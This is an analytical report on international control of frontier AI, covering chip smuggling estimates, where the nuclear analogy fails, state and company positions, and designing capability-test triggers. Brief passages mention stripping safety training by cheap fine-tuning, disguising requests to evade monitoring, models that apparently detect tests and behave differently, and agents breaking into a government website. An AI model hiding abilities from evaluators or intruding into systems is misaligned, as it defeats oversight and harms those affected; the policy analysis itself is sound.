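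Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods of counting the same chips. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may not have arrived, then raises it because investigators probably detect only about a quarter of the smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

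Both estimates depend heavily on guesses, especially about the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, though both use some of the same news reports. An earlier central estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, roughly in line with Epoch AI's figure of about 169,000.

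One of the larger allegations concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A register checked against regular inspections would have exposed the difference of about 50,000 early. It would not have shown where the missing processors were, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

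The central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Working together, 660,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days, so an inventory that was 97 per cent complete, which would be very good for most goods, could still miss a large amount of compute. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the smuggled chips have gone to many buyers and would be hard to gather in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar calculation from ownership records. They think about a million chips may be impossible to account for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

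Inspectors may also be able to find smuggled chips, since selling them is legal inside China and the Chinese government could probably locate many of them if it wanted to. If China joined an agreement and declared them, the inventory would improve considerably. It would still need to cover rented compute, which is generally legal under the American rules and which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a good part of them in other countries' data centres.

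## Where the comparison with physical materials fails

Even a complete register of the world's AI chips would be useful only while dangerous models needed large numbers of those chips. Belfield finds the analogy between training a model and enriching uranium "highly suggestive", because both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. But nuclear control also relies on three other facts about uranium. Nobody can copy it, a bomb always takes kilograms of it, and a laboratory can measure how enriched it is. Compute and the models it produces differ on all three points.

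### Copying the finished model

Unlike a state that hands over 25 kg of uranium-235, a developer that hands over a model's weights may still have them, and so may anyone who handled the file on the way. A promise to delete the model is therefore hard to verify. Barnett points out that ordinary training already creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded the whole run, someone might still work out the weights from physical traces, such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than an outside thief.

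Controlling chips mainly limits who can make a model. Once the weights are public or stolen, anyone with a few suitable chips can run it. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware, and that by 2025 the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million public models. Most of these are presumably harmless, and the largest do not fit on an ordinary computer. But even an authority that owned every large data centre would lose most of its control over a model once somebody published it.

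The authority's time to act depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Scher puts the open-source community "perhaps several months" behind the frontier in 2026. This is a rough judgement, and the lag may be longer for some abilities than for others. If the estimate is about right, an authority that spent a year testing a frontier model and negotiating restrictions on it would often finish after people could download a similar model.

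A model's safeguards are also easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed model through OpenAI's own paid service, so keeping the weights secret does not protect the safeguards if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

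Gomes concludes that governments should control the hardware that runs models instead of restricting the models' publication. He argues that many poorer countries depend on open models, and that restrictions would push users towards unsupervised suppliers. His plan would need new chips that can report what they run, and would not cover the millions of older chips. Barnett thinks that containing a dangerous model after training would mean monitoring even small clusters and might be prohibitively difficult. Controlling chips would still have some value at that stage, because a government or company would need a great many of them to run millions of copies.

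### The amount needed keeps falling

Better bomb designs can use somewhat less plutonium, but the physics of the chain reaction limits the reduction. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how far AI developers can reduce the compute they need.

Analysts describe these savings with the idea of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain,

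where the efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data have reduced the compute needed for the same capability. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would once have taken 3 × 10^24.

Suppose training efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years, a fixed compute threshold *T* permits a model that would originally have taken T × g^t. Over three years, the multiplier is 3^3 = 27 if efficiency triples each year and 6^3 = 216 if it grows sixfold. To hold capability constant, an authority would have to divide its limit by the same number, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10^22 or 5 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a run at the original limit, about two months for one at 4 × 10^22, and a little over a week for one at 5 × 10^21.

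Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3, from a 2024 study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6. Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also finds that published estimates, including their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300.

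The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell, using models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. It then averages the rates for different levels, using subjective weights. By this estimate, the compute needed to match an existing capability halves every two months.

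| Estimate | Efficiency growth a year | What a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to become after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* | About 3 | 4 × 10^22 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^21 |
| MIRI | About 60 | 5 × 10^18 |

The spread is so wide partly because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and partly because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend. Direct comparisons of individual models also give widely varying results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the annual gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 on the paper's own scale.

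*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from larger training runs instead of a stream of new inventions. It compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in one of 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave the same way, a developer confined to small runs would benefit less from them, and the authority's limit would stay effective for longer. On this evidence, Epoch AI puts the improvement at 2.23 times a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. But the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

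A limit on compute might slow algorithmic research, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett found in an earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically. A limit loose enough to allow a normal AI industry would therefore become less effective as algorithms improved.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can revise the AI Act's compute threshold without a full parliamentary vote, and suggests using tests of models' abilities to decide how far to move it. But each time regulators lower a threshold, the rule covers more developers and smaller clusters. Nuclear inspectors have never had to cut the significant quantity a hundredfold, which would have required them to search universities for grams of plutonium.

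Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the authority's purpose. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10 times a year. The leading developers therefore keep getting further ahead of anyone with a fixed stock of chips. A body that only wants to supervise the most capable current systems can let its threshold rise with them. If it wants to keep a particular ability, such as designing a virus, out of everyone's reach, its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and at some point it would cover ordinary computers.

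### Telling dangerous use from ordinary use

An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample. Power stations mostly use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs far more. The consultants of 1946 had hoped that denaturing would make the line between safe and dangerous material clearer. AI chips have no civilian grade, because the same chip can do all kinds of work.

The closest equivalent to a denatured chip is one that can exchange data with other chips only slowly. Belfield suggests limiting chips this way to stop buyers from joining them into a cluster large enough for frontier training, while leaving the chips useful for smaller jobs. Like denaturing, this would make misuse slower and harder but not impossible.

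Once a dangerous model exists, an authority would also have to supervise how people use it. Barnett describes two methods. The authority could look for prohibited work, such as developing a biological weapon, or it could let chips run only approved models. Scher warns that users could disguise their requests to fool the software that looks for prohibited work. He compares approved lists to the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Inspectors would also often have to judge a user's purpose, which the 1946 plan was meant to spare them.

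Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy says in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify, because advanced projects may be secret, the users are numerous and the technology can be built into so many systems. He is probably right about AI in general, but his claim is too strong for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford and which take place in buildings visible in satellite images.

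### One site or many

In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers prefer to put all the chips in one place. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) describes a family of methods called DiLoCo that require less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps, and then the sites average their changes. If they do this every 50 steps, they communicate a fiftieth as often. Newer versions let the sites keep computing while they exchange data, and can combine different types of chip.

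These methods already work outside the laboratory. The developers of Covenant-72B, a modest-sized language model by frontier standards, used one of them, and their hardware spent 94.5% of its time computing instead of waiting for data. For much larger runs, Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which concluded that developers could link big data centres to train a single model. Its example has 23 sites, 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and a total power draw of 10 GW. Averaging copies of a model wastes some of the training work, because the copies drift apart when they train separately.

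Linking 23 enormous sites would not hide them, since each is easy to spot on its own. But an authority would have to add up a run's computation across all its sites, and smaller sites would be harder to find. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, registering smaller ones, or asking internet companies to look for unusual traffic. Each measure would make oversight more intrusive, and a skilled opponent might defeat the traffic checks.

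Uranium enrichment plants also became smaller. The diffusion plants of the 1940s were among the largest buildings in the world and used enormous amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, need only a few per cent as much electricity for the same output. Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence services found it, and their governments revealed it in 2009. Centrifuge designs could also be copied. Abdul Qadeer Khan took plans from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

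Centrifuges made nuclear control harder but still possible, because builders needed uranium and thousands of precisely made machines, and exporting countries could watch for orders. Controls on compute could likewise work without ruling out all secret use. But centrifuges took decades to replace gaseous diffusion, while the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall severalfold in a single year.

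### Ability gained after training or from other models

A training threshold works best if a model's abilities are more or less fixed when training ends. But developers can also improve results by using more computation when the model runs. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A user can ask for many answers and keep the best one, or run the model as an agent that uses tools and corrects its mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such methods can give a model trained below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP the abilities of a frontier model.

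Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. The total is

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

That is two millionths of the computation in a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and a single H100 at 40% utilisation could do it in under an hour and a half. Barnett replies that if a dangerous ability needs a very large amount of computation at this stage, only big clusters could supply it, and an authority would already be monitoring them. This is reasonable for large campaigns but less reassuring for a single hard problem.

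Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers, is another way to avoid a compute threshold. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for frontier models, which is far from certain, the student of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

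The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, which companies sell, and not its weights. Answers bought from one model can help to make another, whereas nobody can make plutonium out of electricity bought from a reactor. Gomes lists some countermeasures, including hidden marks in a model's output and lawsuits over copying, but these mostly help after the copying has happened. A regulator could also count the teacher's computation towards the student's total, if it knew which teacher the developer had used.

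Distillation still requires someone to build the more capable model that the student model learns from, so an authority that delayed the most capable models would also delay their students. Once licensed companies had started to sell an ability, the authority would have much more trouble confining it to those companies.

### The physical side of development

Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible software by arguing that, although the trained model may be intangible, developing it takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. In 2024 he suggested that a training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 GW of power. By November 2026 the largest site had reached about 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a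 year, so his projection does not look excessive.

He also points out that AI chips have an advantage over uranium because they go out of date within a few years, while a government could still use uranium it stockpiled in 1950. A company that can no longer buy the newest chips soon falls behind its competitors, so an authority that withheld them would gain influence fairly quickly.

Belfield's reply is convincing for frontier AI. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced, and both have happened to some extent since he wrote. Developers using old chips with better algorithms may not be able to compete with the leading companies, but they can reach an ability that was new a few years earlier.

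### Checking limits on research

If research keeps reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, an authority could try to restrict that research. Scher describes 28 measures, in four groups, that governments might use to verify such restrictions, but does not decide which research to prohibit.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants |
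| Supervising known companies | Resident auditors, automatic review of code, registration of research plans |
| Checking known chips | Review of training methods and data, approved lists of models |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous tools | Security for algorithms and data, limits on AI systems that can do AI research |

Some of these measures have long been used in other fields. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. American law even restricts ideas, treating information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

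Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. He also favours reviewing the code of every training run on a monitored cluster. A group that found a better algorithm in a small hidden laboratory would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and code reviewers at that cluster could notice the unfamiliar method. Code review would miss a group that used only hidden chips, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

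A legal ban would discourage many people even if detection were poor. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The remaining research might also be disproportionately important, particularly if AI systems were doing it. Inspectors can interview a few tens of thousands of human experts, but AI systems can be copied and may need only chips to do the work.

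These measures could also do serious harm. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Uranium accounting requires a power company to report its fuel, but inspectors checking compliance with limits on AI research would need to know what scientists were thinking about. That is much closer to the inspection of people that the consultants of 1946 expected everyone to resent.

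### Differences beyond the material

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven ways in which early nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | International, widely held and more public |
| Economic role | Uncertain value, used in a few places | Used around the world, with lower barriers to entry |
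| Visibility of the danger | Fairly easy to understand | Subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic-seeming |
| Accidents | Probably easier to manage | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Tests and missiles visible from outside; supply controls disrupt little industry | Harder in both respects |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious plateau |

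This comparison dates from 2021, and parts of it are out of date. The leading developers now keep their weights and many of their methods secret, and outsiders can see the largest data centres in satellite images. The most serious difference may be in strategic value. A country that already has enough bombs to deter an attack gives up little by agreeing to stop making them, but a country with a leading AI model may still expect to gain a great deal from the next one.

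Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear diplomacy followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities, whereas AI may not cause such obvious harm before governments have to decide what to do. But they also think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and have less directly opposed interests, which favours international oversight of AI.

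Chesterman objects to the comparison itself. Nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, while AI is an "amorphous term" with very wide applications. Atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expects weaponised AI to be neither. He also observes that organisations such as the United Nations are often badly suited to dealing directly with private companies. His criticism is strong against an agency for AI as a whole. It is weaker for frontier training, which is expensive and currently hard to hide, but becomes stronger again once a developer has finished a model and others can run it.

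### What an authority could own or watch

Ownership is useful when the owner can withhold what it owns, a power that Euratom's nominal title to nuclear fuel doesn't give it. Leaving aside whether states would agree, the inputs to frontier AI and the finished models divide roughly as follows by whether an owner could withhold them.

| Input or product | Strongest realistic control | Main weakness |
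|---|---|---|
| New AI chips and the factories that make them | Ownership | Any factory outside the agreement |
| Large data centres | Ownership | Undeclared sites |
| Chips already sold in small numbers | Incomplete watching | Too many owners and locations |
| Researchers and unpublished methods | Watching | Secret projects and the difficulty of judging purpose |
| Weights that a developer keeps private | Watching | No proof that other copies do not exist |
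| Public data and published algorithms | Neither | Anyone can copy them |
| Weights that are public or stolen | Neither | Anyone with enough chips to run them can use them |

An authority that owned new chips and large data centres would own the means of training the next frontier model, but not the knowledge of how to train it with less compute. To keep others from reaching a fixed level of capability, it would also have to inspect private companies and restrict some research.

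The division also changes over time, mostly in one direction. Barnett judges that a government that lost track of its chips would struggle to recover them, and that undoing the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a better algorithm would be almost impossible. States that start inspections later may find more chips in unknown hands and more models that need only a few of them.

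## State consent and how an advisory body could gain powers

According to the UN panel's July assessment, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. International inspectors cannot enter the clusters in these countries, and no international authority can own them, unless the two governments agree.

### Who can withhold chips and models

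The American government's control extends well beyond its own territory because it licenses exports of Nvidia's advanced chips. It has approved some sales to China, including the H200, according to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA. Chinese companies could usually rent more powerful chips abroad, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Four days later President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and wanted China to get only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces the ban on building abroad, the American share of compute will probably rise.

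A few other governments could interrupt the supply. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's lithography machines, TSMC has its main factories in Taiwan, and two of the three big makers of memory for AI chips are South Korean. China's best countermeasure is probably to restrict mineral exports. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November and that Beijing had threatened to respond to the new American rules.

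The United States also withheld a finished model when it suspended Anthropic's most capable one in June 2026 and then let only selected American institutions use it. The government had legal power over the company, though it owned neither the chips nor the weights. Customers reached the model over the internet, so Anthropic could cut them off within hours. This worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. One state thus exercised licensing power, the fourth of the five levels of authority, over users everywhere. An international body would need the United States to share that power.

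### The leaders' call and the Security Council

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The 22 leaders who endorsed it include those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution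 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to A News.

This body would handle monitoring and standards, the second and third levels, though the leaders left open whether a state would have to admit its staff. Their call sets no thresholds and binds nobody. The signatories also have at most a tenth of the computing power in the large clusters, so they have few chips to withhold. They have more power as customers, especially the European Union, whose AI Act already applies to any developer that sells there.

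The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. When the Security Council discussed AI two days later, their representatives took different positions (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that companies could not be left to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The lack of British and French signatures is therefore weak evidence that the two countries oppose international rules.

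Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and said that governments should build their own expertise and share best practices. In Shenzhen in November, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, though he said that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". His administration is therefore willing to discuss the risks, but it refuses to give an international organisation authority over them.

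China is friendlier to international institutions in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported United Nations discussions about an institution to govern AI. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, terms broad enough to cover anything from a hotline to a treaty. On 19 November President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. But Xi has not offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories either, so the two leaders are closer than the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests.

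### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have gone furthest in talks with each other. In New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) adds that the negotiators did not discuss American controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi accepted Bessent's proposal in Washington a few days later. They also set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting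 on brakes".

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would agree on "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when negotiators would write them. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in writing, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither has explained how it would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached and published a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

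On the scale of authority, the U.S.-China dialogue is advisory and involves no international body. The incident channel resembles monitoring, but neither side has gained a right to information. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. Nothing published so far establishes whether Washington would have had to report the break-in, or how soon, if the site had been Chinese.

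The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a more precise rule in 1988. Each had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. They could write such a rule because a launch is an obvious event that the other side can detect anyway. For AI incidents, the governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and then require companies to report incidents to them.

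### What the companies and the Secretary-General want

OpenAI's proposals go further than the American government's. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested an American-led body like the IAEA, with China as a member. He said one way to build it would be to connect the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Altman proposed his forum, which would reward compliance with access to models. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published in September, called for compatible international standards for measuring capabilities and for deciding when development should slow or stop. He wants binding rules to come first from the American Congress and to apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most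 capable systems. Until then OpenAI would decide under its own framework when a model is too dangerous to continue.

At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. The ban would bind states, but most have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so verification would be the new element. Neither company has proposed putting its computing power under international ownership.

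On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about incidents and near misses. But the summit's declaration was mostly about investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. Many governments may care more about getting compute than about limiting it, so a future body could offer them access to chips.

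| | Highest level accepted or proposed | Open or refused |
|---|---|---|
| 22 leaders | Standards, with some verification | Whether states must admit inspectors |
| United States | Advice, plus alerts to and from China | Refuses any global regulator |
| China | Advice and alerts; stronger regulation in general terms | Has offered no inspection |
| OpenAI | Standards, including when to slow or stop | Wants American leadership |
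| Amodei | Standards and verification, and a ban on one use | Who would verify |
| Guterres | Independent oversight within a framework | Its legal force |

Nobody in the table proposes international licensing or exclusive ownership. The United States itself uses licensing, through export controls, but does not want anyone else to apply it to American companies.

### Adding agreements to an existing agency

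An agency can start with few powers and gain more as states sign further agreements with it. The IAEA began this way in 1957. Its Statute let it inspect its own projects and anything else a state asked it to. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. By 1968 the Board of Governors had extended the rules to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories, but they still applied only to items that a state submitted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required most of its members to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, and the IAEA approved a model agreement for this in 1971. The additional protocol followed in 1997, six years after inspectors discovered nuclear work that Iraq had hidden.

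Rules covering all of a country's nuclear material came 14 years after the Statute, and the additional protocol came 40 years after it. IAEA membership did not bind a state to any of the new rules. Each government had to sign its own agreement, and some still refuse the additional protocol. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

The IAEA could take on the new work because by 1991 it already had trained inspectors, laboratories and a board where governments could argue over a draft. The UN panel on AI has expertise but none of these, and its forty part-time volunteers could not inspect anything. The network of national institutes that Lehane suggested would be a better starting point, because its staff already test unreleased models. The institutes could begin by running the same test on the same model and comparing results. A later agreement could give them the right to enter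 laboratories that they now visit by invitation.

The history is less encouraging about which countries the new powers would cover. Washington and Moscow both supported wider inspections because these applied mainly to other countries. The American and Chinese governments might agree just as easily on inspections of data centres in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. Those inspections would help prevent chip smuggling and secret projects by third countries, but they would not cover most frontier AI development.

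### A framework first and limits later

States can also begin with a treaty with hardly any obligations and add them in protocols. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, promising to do research, share information and keep meeting. They had failed to agree on limits for any chemical, but they set limits thirty months later in the Montreal Protocol.

Climate negotiators copied the method with less success. The framework convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for industrial countries. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from the protocol before the first round of targets ended. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a worse precedent, since it had no inspectors and talks on a protocol to add them collapsed in 2001.

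A framework is easy to join because a government can sign it without joining any later agreements. For the same reason, it does little to bring in a state that doesn't want limits. The ozone negotiators had unusually favorable conditions, because there were only a few large producers and substitutes were already being developed. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody can offer them a substitute for it.

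Much depends on what the drafters include at the start. If states adopt the framework Guterres wants, it could require them to report serious incidents and large training runs. It could also include a procedure for tightening limits without new ratification, as the Montreal Protocol does. The voting rule would then be the hardest part to negotiate. The American government would be very unlikely to accept a rule that let a majority of small states limit American training runs, while a unanimity rule would let any member block every change. A compromise might require both a majority of members and the consent of states with most of the world's compute. Today that would give the United States a veto, and China too if the drafters set the required share of compute above about 85 per cent. This rule would be unpopular, but more realistic than expecting the two countries to obey when outvoted.

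### Powers that start with an event

Governments could instead agree in advance to expand a body's powers once specified conditions are met. The United Nations' advisers came close to suggesting this in 2024, when they wrote that a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, might become necessary if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They did not say how to measure seriousness or concentration.

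Powers that take effect only after a specified event are attractive because states can agree to them while the event is hypothetical. A government that rejects inspections today might agree to accept them once a model can design a new virus, particularly if it doubts that such a model will exist soon. A government that expects to have the first such model will be more cautious about agreeing.

Existing treaties show how triggers fail. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community could impose quotas in a "manifest crisis", but ministers had to agree that there was one, and in 1959 they refused. The IAEA's Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, yet it waited almost fifteen months to do so after its finding against Iran in June 2025. In both cases the triggering event had arguably happened, but governments used their discretion to block or delay the response.

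Diplomats tried to remove that discretion when they lifted United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2015. If any party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since any permanent member could use it to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China called the move invalid and declined to apply the sanctions. Unlike the High Authority's trigger, this one worked as written, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the result.

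The capability thresholds in the leaders' call would have a much smaller effect, because crossing one would only lead to a meeting. That makes them easier for governments to accept. But if governments start negotiating a response only at the meeting, the model that crossed the threshold may be in general use before they finish.

### What a trigger would have to state

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of the leading AI companies and ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The organisers named no specific lines, partly because they were unsure of the wording and thought that a specific line might ruin the project. Specific lines would probably have lost them signatories, but with a month of 2026 left,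 governments still have to do the difficult work of agreeing on them.

Suppose they wanted a trigger for models that can break into computer networks. It would need at least the following.

| What the rule must settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or taught by such a model, including those in internal use |
| Which ability counts | Breaking into a simulated company network without human help |
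| How testers measure it | 200 attempts with the model's safeguards off and a fixed budget of time and tools |
| What result sets it off | 28 successes |
| Who runs the test | Staff of two national institutes, on the developer's computers |
| What a refusal means | The same as 28 successes |
| What happens immediately | No release and no larger training run for 90 days, and tighter security for the weights |
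| What needs a vote | Extending these measures or ending them early |
| How the rule changes | A yearly review of the tests and the required result |

The number of attempts matters because a model does not succeed or fail consistently. Suppose governments can tolerate a model that succeeds in 10 per cent of its break-in attempts but want to catch one that succeeds in 20 per cent. With only 50 attempts, testers would have to set the threshold for flagging a model at 10 successes to keep false alarms below 5 per cent. They would then catch a model with a true rate of 20 per cent only about 56 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts and a threshold of 28 successes, they would catch about 99 per cent of such models and still keep false alarms below 5 per cent.

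This arithmetic assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Some models appear to detect tests and behave differently, and a tester with better tools might get more successes from the same weights. A test can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but a poor result doesn't rule it out. By the time a test reveals an ability, the weights already exist and someone could steal them, which is why the immediate measures include security.

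Refusing a test has to count as failing it, or a developer with a dangerous model would decline to be tested. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report similarly treated an unauthorised uranium mine as a danger signal, whatever its purpose. The pause starts immediately because open models may trail the frontier by only several months.

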